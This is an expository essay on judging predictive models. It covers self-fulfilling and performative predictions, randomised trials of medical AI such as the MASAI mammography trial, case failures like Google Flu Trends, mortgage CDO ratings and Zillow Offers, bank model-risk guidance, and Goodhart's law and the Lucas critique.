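Take 1,000 hospital patients and a model that flags 100 of them as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 45 of the other 900. If the model runs silently, so that nobody sees its alarms, 60 per cent of them turn out to be correct and the AUROC is 0.76. (For a model that only says yes or no, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 60/105 and 855/895.)

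Now suppose that doctors see the alarms and treat the flagged patients, which prevents 40 of the 60 deteriorations. Only 20 per cent of the alarms now look correct, and the AUROC falls to 0.61. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might switch the model off even though it is helping patients.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) suggest in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this effect could help explain the low AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan. That is possible, but the late alarms and the leaked antibiotic orders seem a more likely explanation.

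### A harmful model whose AUROC rises

The reverse case is more worrying. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. It decides to keep the therapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses the growth rate of the tumour, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps. With some invented numbers:

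| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model ranks patients better than before because the two groups have moved further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen under ordinary conditions. They assumed that doctors had previously treated everybody or nobody, and that they now use the model to treat one of two groups. In that setting, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

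| Earlier practice | Doctors now treat | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row of the table and the ward alarms in the first. In simulations of treatments that help on average, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The table simplifies what happens in real hospitals, where doctors rarely treat everyone alike and AUROC also changes with the mix of patients.

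Checking calibration would have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy model, which predicted 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changed nobody's chance of the predicted outcome. This means that either doctors treated each group as before, or the treatment they changed had no effect on that outcome. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is not. If radiotherapy had not affected survival in the patients who lost it, withholding it would have left calibration unchanged and spared them the side effects.

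### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges applicants more when it predicts a high risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose that 8 per cent of some group of borrowers default when the bank charges everyone the same rate. Once the bank sets rates by predicted risk, let

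default rate = 8% + 0.2 × predicted risk

A model trained on the old data predicts a default rate of 8 per cent. When the bank acts on this prediction, 9.6 per cent default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 9.6 per cent, and 9.92 per cent default. With further retraining, both figures settle at 10 per cent.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model like the final one performatively stable. Write D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that result when people act on a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the penalty on a prediction. A model θ* is stable if

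θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(case; θ) over D(θ*)

No other model of the same type would have predicted better in the conditions that using θ* produced, so retraining returns the same model.

A stable model can still do harm. The bank's predictions of 10 per cent are perfectly calibrated, yet two borrowers in every hundred default because of them. If the hospital retrained its radiotherapy model, the new model would predict 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and that prediction would be right for as long as doctors withheld radiotherapy from them.

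In the bank example, each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining gap. If defaults rose by more than a point for each point of predicted risk, each round would move the predictions further from the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the penalty is suitably curved, and that it can fail to converge otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability without those conditions. These are methods whose total error stays close to that of the best single model in hindsight.

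Performativity also removes the guarantee behind proper scoring rules, which holds only if the forecast cannot change the event's probability. The bank's stable forecast of 10 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.09. If the bank instead predicted no defaults and charged everyone the ordinary rate, 8 per cent would default, and this badly calibrated forecast would get a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.08.

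In this example the better score coincides with fewer defaults, but a model can also score well by making bad outcomes more certain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that influence events and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. Passing those tests does not show whether the predictors' influence helped anyone.

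### What randomisation adds

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive care with or without the model, then compare the health of the two groups. They do not need to compare predictions with outcomes, so the 40 patients whom the ward alarms saved count as a benefit rather than as errors. Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces a model gives weaker evidence, because staff, treatments and patients also change over time.

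Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising clinicians, so that some have access to the model and others do not. If patients were randomised instead, a doctor who learns from the model's scores for some patients might start to treat the others differently.

### The MASAI trial

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

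The software, Transpara, is a neural network that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk that it shows cancer and marks suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk. If about one examination in ten needs a second reading, 100 examinations take 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45 per cent fewer. The measured fall in workload was 44 per cent.

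*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI support in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, a ratio of 1.29 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some would never have caused trouble. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and they include cancers that the radiologists missed.

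The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, here saving radiologists' time. The researchers decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent, which is a ratio above 1.20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support met this criterion.

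### Whether "12 per cent fewer" is a real reduction

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12 per cent fewer interval cancers and gave the correct counts, 82 compared with 93, but the trial did not demonstrate a reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so it includes no difference. If AI support made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 40 per cent of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also calls the reduction non-significant.

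The uncertainty is large because interval cancers are rare. A standard approximation gives the interval from the two counts alone:

0.88 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

At the same rates, the trial would have needed more than half a million women for the upper end to fall below 1.

The university also reported 27 per cent fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59. The same formula gives a range of about 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio of these counts, so this difference could also be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

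Sensitivity did rise significantly with AI support, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while specificity stayed at 98.5 per cent. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The extra detections would have raised it to about 78 per cent even if AI support had prevented no interval cancers. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between rounds. The rest of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. The European panel considers it a sign of real benefit that most of the extra tumours were small. The next rounds of screening will be a better test, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if radiologists simply found the extra ones earlier.

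### What MASAI validates

People who compare opaque models with drugs have evidence like MASAI in mind. The researchers tested version 1.7 of one product, used with Swedish radiologists under set rules for who reads which image. The mammograms also came from one manufacturer's equipment, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial does not directly support using software to read mammograms without a radiologist. It also did not test five-year risk scores such as Allix5's, which have a different target and lead to different decisions.

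The product has already changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version had a higher AUROC for screen-detected and interval cancers combined, 0.928 against 0.908. It gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent.

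Version 2.1 brought no such gain for interval cancers, which mattered most in MASAI. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of the 200 cases, but version 2.1 raised 23 cases to the top score and lowered 24 from it. A radiologist used to the old version would have no obvious way to tell why these scores had changed, which is the problem of update opacity. Version 2.1 also gave the top score to 31 per cent of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25 per cent.

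These figures give little reason to expect version 2.1 to do worse than 1.7 in a trial like MASAI. But they come from old images that radiologists had read without either version, so they cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new marks and scores.

The trial also leaves open whether AI support saves lives. Sánchez points out that none of its analyses included overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome. The non-inferior rate of interval cancers is reassuring about deaths, but it is only an indirect measure of missed disease.

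### Accurate models that did not help

In Denmark, Stig Blomberg and colleagues tested a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 5,242 calls. The program identified 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, but dispatchers recognised more than 90 per cent with or without its alerts. The difference of about three percentage points between dispatchers with and without alerts could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Dispatchers often disregarded the alerts. They also missed few cardiac arrests without them, so even an accurate program could help only in those few cases.

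A trial of diagnosis from written cases had a similar result. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, according to Sánchez. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the doctors who could consult it scored well below it, so a more accurate model would not necessarily have helped them more.

A much larger American trial covered 288,832 clinical interactions. The program found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as the comparison method, but clinicians accepted only 22 per cent of its alerts, and measures of quality of care did not improve significantly.

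### Reviews of the randomised trials

Ceccarelli and colleagues collected 54 randomised trials of AI in healthcare from searches up to January 2026. They classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. These results are weaker evidence about predictive models than they seem, because only 15 of the trials tested systems that predict outcomes or advise on decisions, while 22 tested chatbots and similar programs.

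Counting positive trials also gives a pilot with 20 doctors the same weight as a trial with thousands of patients. Ceccarelli and colleagues judged only 16 of the 54 trials to be at low risk of bias, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials. A trial usually counted as positive if its main outcome, such as the number of polyps a doctor found, improved significantly. MASAI is not among the 54, but it would count as neutral by that rule, even though AI support met the standard the researchers had set for it.

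The reviewers noticed that the software in the disappointing decision-support trials was not built into clinicians' normal work. It produced an alert or an extra risk score that a busy clinician had to respond to. This pattern fits the Danish and American trials, but the reviewers looked for it after seeing the results, and it rests on only a few trials.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed a narrower field and found nine studies, six of them randomised. The software consistently improved what doctors did. In one trial with 598 sepsis patients, a warning to doctors and pharmacists cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The evidence that the software reduced deaths was weaker. Four studies reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised. In the only randomised trial with deaths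 as its main outcome, the benefit was concentrated in patients the algorithm had classed as high risk.

Few products reach a trial of this kind. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Thirty-four of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial. For three, researchers had measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

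## Case reports of models that failed

Few predictive models go through a randomised trial, and people often judge opaque models by famous failures instead. Three of the best known are Google Flu Trends, the credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008, and the home-buying business Zillow Offers. For each, it helps to know what the model predicted and how, what its developers had tested it on, how people discovered the error, and whether opacity caused or hid the error.

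### How Google Flu Trends worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness, and publishes them one to two weeks later. In November 2008 Google began to estimate the same percentage from searches, with a delay of about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They counted how often Americans had made each of the 50 million most common searches in each week. They then tested every search separately to see how well it tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions, ranked the searches by their fit, and found that adding up the top 45 worked best. The final model was a single equation:

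logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 terms, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). The form was very simple, with only β₀ and β₁ to fit. But the model was opaque to everyone outside Google, because Google published only the topics the 45 terms fell under and never the terms themselves.

Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in each of nine regions. Its estimates for 42 later weeks, which they had held back from the fitting, had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

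The test was weaker than it looks because the 1,152 points came from only four flu seasons, and anything that happens every winter will fit four winters fairly well. The 100 best-fitting searches included some about high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season, and the fit dropped steeply when "oscar nominations" was added as the 81st term. None of the 45 chosen terms was so obviously irrelevant, but even searches about bronchitis may partly track the time of year. The held-back weeks covered just one more ordinary winter, so testing on them could not show whether the model was tracking flu or only the season.

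### The missed outbreak and the overestimates

A new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) calculated how much flu-like illness exceeded the normal level for the season. The excess in Google's national estimates was about 3 per cent of the excess in the CDC's data.

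Staff at Google and the CDC had the search terms, so they could look for the reason. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, report that 48 per cent of the searches counted by the model were about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, or their symptoms. During the pandemic people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness suggested. In September 2009 Google switched to a new version with about 160 terms, most of them more directly related to flu. It fitted the spring outbreak well, but its developers had built it using data from that outbreak.

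The new version later overestimated flu-like illness instead. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it put flu-like illness at 10.6 per cent of visits, when the CDC's figure was 6.1 per cent. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Correlation, the measure that Google had relied on, barely registered these errors. Estimates that are always exactly double the truth have a perfect correlation with it. Olson and colleagues calculated a national correlation of about 0.95 for 2012–13. They got about the same for the spring of 2009, when the model had missed nearly all of the extra illness. (Cook and colleagues got only 0.29 for that outbreak, using slightly different weeks, so the measure is also unstable over short periods.)

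Lazer's team found that CDC data three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's model did. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested an even simpler rule, which uses last week's official figure as the estimate for this week. From 2007 to 2015 this rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. That test gave the rule an unfair advantage because it used the CDC's final figures, which had been revised as late reports arrived. With the figures first released, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

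### What went wrong, and how much recalibration would have repaired

One of the two causes Lazer and colleagues gave was "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace traditional data and methods rather than add to them. Searching 50 million terms for matches to 1,152 data points was likely to find some that matched by chance.

The other was change in the search engine. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms. Someone who typed "fever" might now click through to a search about flu. The model assumed that a given amount of illness always produced the same share of searches, but Google's changes were altering that share.

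This explanation is plausible but unproven. Lazer's team did not have the 45 terms, so they had to use Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches resembling a given series of data. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors. Others blamed alarming news coverage, which Ginsberg and colleagues had warned could push the estimates up. Lazer's team replied that a media panic in one winter could not explain two years of overestimates. Olson and colleagues complained that secrecy about the terms made the cause hard to find.

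Anyone could therefore see the error by comparing Google's estimates with the CDC's, even though secrecy hid its cause. It could also be corrected without knowing the search terms, because it persisted from week to week. Suppose the model's estimate for a recent week was 9 per cent and the official figure turned out to be 6 per cent. If this week's estimate is 10.5 per cent, multiplying it by 6/9 gives 7 per cent, which is probably closer. Lazer's team used a more elaborate method, combining Google's estimates with delayed CDC data and refitting regularly. The average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google alone, 0.31 for the delayed CDC data alone and 0.23 for the combination. The team concluded that regular recalibration could have largely repaired the model.

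Later studies reached similar conclusions. Kandula and Shaman (2019) found in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that a correction based on the previous three weeks cut the mean squared error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's first figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's data to a constantly updated model reduced its error by 16 to 53 per cent.

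Katsikopoulos and colleagues take the episode as evidence for simple, transparent rules. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, asks whether the advantage of such rules comes from adaptability instead. Adaptability seems the better explanation, because Kandula and Shaman made their correction with a random forest, which is harder to follow than Google's original equation. Google updated the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed it in 2015.

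### The ratings of mortgage securities

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from a pool of home loans. Its issuer divides the claims on the pool into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so investors in the top one lose money only if a great many borrowers default. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, has the same structure but is backed by a pool of other debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks built many CDOs out of tranches of mortgage-backed securities, and rating agencies gave most of this debt their top grade, AAA.

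To rate a top tranche, an agency has to estimate how likely the debts are to default together. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Gaussian Copula and Modelling Practices in Investment Banking*, describe the family of models that people in finance used for such estimates. The statistician David Li had published a version in 2000, and anyone with some training in probability can follow the simplest form. Each loan i gets a score

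Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

where M stands for the state of the economy, which all the loans share, and Zᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, which is −1.645 if the chance of default is 5 per cent. The number ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two loans.

Take five loans that each default with probability 5 per cent, and a tranche that loses money only if all five do. If the loans are independent, the probability is 0.05⁵. If they are perfectly correlated, one default means five. In between, the formula gives:

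| Correlation ρ | Chance that all five default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 640 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

The same five loans could support an excellent rating or a poor one, depending on a number that nobody can observe directly. Errors in estimating each loan's risk also compound. If the true chance of default is 10 per cent instead of 5, five independent loans are 32 times as likely to all default.

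According to Nate Silver's "The Signal and the Noise" (2012), the agency Standard & Poor's had estimated that a AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. By the agency's own later figures, about 28 per cent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 alone multiplies the risk by 200, although the agencies also underestimated how many individual borrowers would default. An official inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

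The ratings agencies had tested their models on a period without a large nationwide fall in American house prices. In the blog post *Can Ratings Agencies be Fixed?*, Felix Salmon reports the finance professor Darrell Duffie's criticism that Moody's adjusted complicated models until they matched past data and then treated the match as evidence about the future. This is accommodation without any guard against overfitting. Held-out data could not have helped much, because nobody had recent records of a large nationwide fall in prices.

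MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, adds an explanation based on how the agencies organised their work. One group of analysts rated mortgage-backed securities and another rated CDOs. When CDOs made of mortgage securities appeared, the second group took the first group's ratings as given and analysed the rest much as it would a CDO made of company debt. But mortgage securities all depend heavily on house prices, whereas companies in different industries can fail for different reasons. No one was responsible for evaluating the whole structure. In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund estimated losses on these CDOs at about $290 billion, more than in any other category.

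The opacity in this case came from investors' reliance on ratings, not from the formula. Many investors did not study the models at all, since a rating reduced a complicated security to a few letters that they could compare with the letters on an ordinary bond. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74 per cent of American fund managers had to follow rules that set a minimum rating for at least some purchases. An investor who did read the formula could have found its sensitivity to correlation in an afternoon, but inspecting even a very simple model like this one would not have revealed the right correlation.

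### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website known for its automatic estimates of house prices, began buying homes in 2018. It renovated them and tried to resell them within months. According to Fortune (2021), its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on a call with analysts that the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. On the same call, Zillow (2021) described testing this idea on historical data and in simulations. Its targets required results per home to stay within two percentage points either way.

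In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the division that bought and sold homes and cut about a quarter of its staff, because house prices had proved far less predictable than it expected. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The division lost $422 million in three months, and Zillow expected it to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. GeekWire reports an analysis of 650 of Zillow's homes, in which 66 per cent were on sale for less than Zillow had paid.

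Part of the problem may have been which owners accepted the company's offers. Suppose the company offers exactly what it expects to sell a home for. Its forecasts are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If owners know what their homes will fetch and accept only offers above that, they accept half of the offers, and the company overpays by an average of 4 per cent on the homes it buys. If owners accept only the most generous tenth of offers, it overpays by an average of nearly 9 per cent.

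About a tenth of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. The second figure is still too pessimistic, since owners don't know the future price of their homes either, and some accept a low offer to avoid the trouble of an ordinary sale. Whatever the size of this effect, it is a distribution shift caused by using the model, and a test on past sales would tend to miss it because the owners of those homes had not sold by accepting the model's offers.

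Zillow also expanded faster than it could learn from its results. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032. It bought more than twice as many homes that quarter as in the second, and more than twice as many in the second as in the first. More than half of the homes it bought in those nine months were therefore bought in the last three, too recently for most of them to have been resold.

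Nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss the model caused. Zillow also blamed shortages of labour and supplies, which delayed renovations while the market cooled. The investor's post *Zillow Time to print some spreads on calls* repeats a news report that Zillow had adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers when prices were rising fast. If that is right, bad forecasts were only partly responsible for the losses, because the higher offers were a business decision. Zillow's rivals kept buying homes at the time, which suggests that the task was not hopeless, although one of them, Redfin, stopped a year later.

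Zillow's model was opaque to outsiders, but the company's staff had the code, the data and every sale price. The losses showed up in the company's accounts. There is no public evidence that staff failed to understand the model, or that a simpler one would have done better.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks rely on models to set prices, judge borrowers and estimate their own losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models. It became the standard account of model validation in American banking, and a third regulator, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

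Like its predecessor, the new guidance divides the work of checking a model into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

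Outcomes analysis and monitoring would have exposed the errors of Google Flu Trends within weeks. They would have been slower to expose a bad rating, because a bond that will default in three years looks like any other until it does. For ratings, the conceptual review would have mattered most, and an obvious question was where the correlation came from. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also tells banks to consider the combined risk of models that share assumptions or data, which applies well to the mortgage CDOs.

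The guidance allows banks to use models that are not interpretable. Where examining a model's theory is impractical, it suggests using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. If a supplier keeps its code secret, the bank should still learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and check the model's results. Some philosophers take a similar position, accepting several kinds of evidence for reliability. The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, so banks should test more complex models more rigorously.

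The new guidance has less force than this list suggests. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI. The agencies were still planning that request in July, according to the consultancy briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

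### Why famous failures are a biased sample

A case report can refute a general claim. Google Flu Trends and the mortgage ratings show that neither a correlation of 0.97 on held-out data nor a readable formula is enough to make a model safe to use. But case reports, however many there are, cannot establish how often opaque models fail or whether they fail more often than simple ones.

A collection of notorious failures doesn't show whether opaque models fail more often than others, because it leaves out how many models of each kind are in use. Suppose 15 of 20 notorious failures involved opaque models, but 9,000 of the 10,000 models in use were opaque. The other models would then have failed notoriously at three times the rate of the opaque ones (5 in 1,000 compared with 15 in 9,000). Journalists may also prefer stories about secret algorithms at famous companies, which would overstate opaque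 models' share of failures.

The same bias can affect the account of a single model. Kandula and Shaman point out that the best-known critique of Google Flu Trends followed an abnormal season. In that season, 2012–13, the model's regional and national estimates had a mean squared error of 5.8, compared with between 0.27 and 0.55 in the five other seasons they studied. The model was still less accurate than the CDC's first figures in those other seasons, so the critics were right that it did badly, but a reader who knew only about 2012–13 would have greatly overestimated its usual error.

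Some model failures are never reported because nobody detects them. People noticed the errors in Google's flu estimates because the CDC published the actual figures every week, and the errors in Zillow's home valuations because the company had to sell the homes it bought. If a bank's model rejects borrowers who would have repaid, the bank's records don't show the mistake because it never made the loans. Published failures therefore come mostly from uses where errors show up quickly or through financial losses, and they provide little evidence about how models fail in other uses.

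Case reports are also weak evidence about causes, because nobody can check what would have happened in 2012 with the old search engine or in 2021 with lower offers. Systematic checks are better. Researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model at many hospitals, for example, could compare those where it did well with those where it did badly. Banks may have the data for a broader comparison, since many keep an inventory of the models they use, including those that have worked without trouble for years. A supervisor could match these inventories with monitoring results to count how often opaque and interpretable models had failed at similar tasks.

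## How measures and targets are distorted when people act on them

People who build predictive models often cannot train them on what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A hospital might use medical costs as a proxy for illness. The scores people use to judge models are also proxies. A proxy that is accurate on past data can still fail once people act on it, because their actions can change what it measures or which cases they select.

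### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to choose the measure of money whose link with national income had been most stable. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that many of these links had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. He meant the remark as a joke and based it on only a few observations.

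Until 1971, Britain's largest banks ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates, and the authorities capped bank lending. A reform that year ended both. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, points out that the gaps between interest rates had stayed the same for decades, so nobody knew how people would move their money if the gaps changed. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, Goodhart (1984) described running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

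*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, by Hacche at the Bank of England, compares predictions from equations fitted to data from 1963 to 1971 with what happened in the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of them, and in eight the error was statistically significant. The equation for a narrower measure, M1, made significant errors in only two. Hacche attributed the M3 errors to banks beginning to compete for large deposits, which made it more attractive to hold money that earned interest. Adding the interest rate on such deposits to the M3 equation helped explain the growth.

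Nobody was manipulating M3 in those years, and Britain did not publish a target for it until 1976. The British case therefore shows a change of rules breaking a statistical link, which differs slightly from a target corrupting a measure. Selection may also explain part of the wider pattern. A central bank that picks the most stable of several links will tend to pick one that was stable partly by luck, so it should expect the link to weaken somewhat. If the chosen measures ended up less reliable than the others, luck would not explain the difference.

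The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure they face to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, schools paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

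The best-known wording of this problem comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because some measures remain good long after they become targets.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a more precise account of why such links break. Suppose that firms hire more people when prices rise faster than workers expected, so that

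unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years inflation varies a little around 2 per cent, and people expect 2 per cent. An economist who knows nothing about expectations fits a line to the data and finds

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × inflation

The line relating inflation to unemployment fits well, and would also pass a test on held-out data from the same years. The government concludes from it that raising inflation to 6 per cent would reduce unemployment to 3 per cent. The policy may work at first, but once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and inflation remains higher than before.

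Someone who knew the first equation could have foreseen this. Lucas concluded that economists who want to compare policies should build their models from things the policies do not change, such as what people want and what firms can produce. Wentworth gives the same reason for preferring models of mechanism when part of a system changes.

The critique is not an argument for readable models as such, because the line the government mistakenly relied on was itself very easy to read. Like Wentworth's argument, it helps only if the account of the mechanism is roughly right, and here the mechanism is how people form expectations. A purely statistical model might even succeed if its data included earlier periods of high inflation.

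### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant arises because a very high score is usually partly luck. Suppose that the quality of 100 schools varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each school's test score is its quality plus noise with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring school will typically score about 35 points above average. By the shrinkage formula, half of that lead, about 18 points, reflects real quality. The best school is typically about 25 points above average in quality, so choosing by score still achieves most of the possible gain.

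*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it. The correction lowers the estimate of the chosen school's quality but cannot recover the quality lost by picking the wrong school. It changes which school is chosen only when some scores are noisier than others, as the averages of small schools are. One could also object that this isn't Goodhart's law, since the link between score and quality across all 100 schools hasn't changed.

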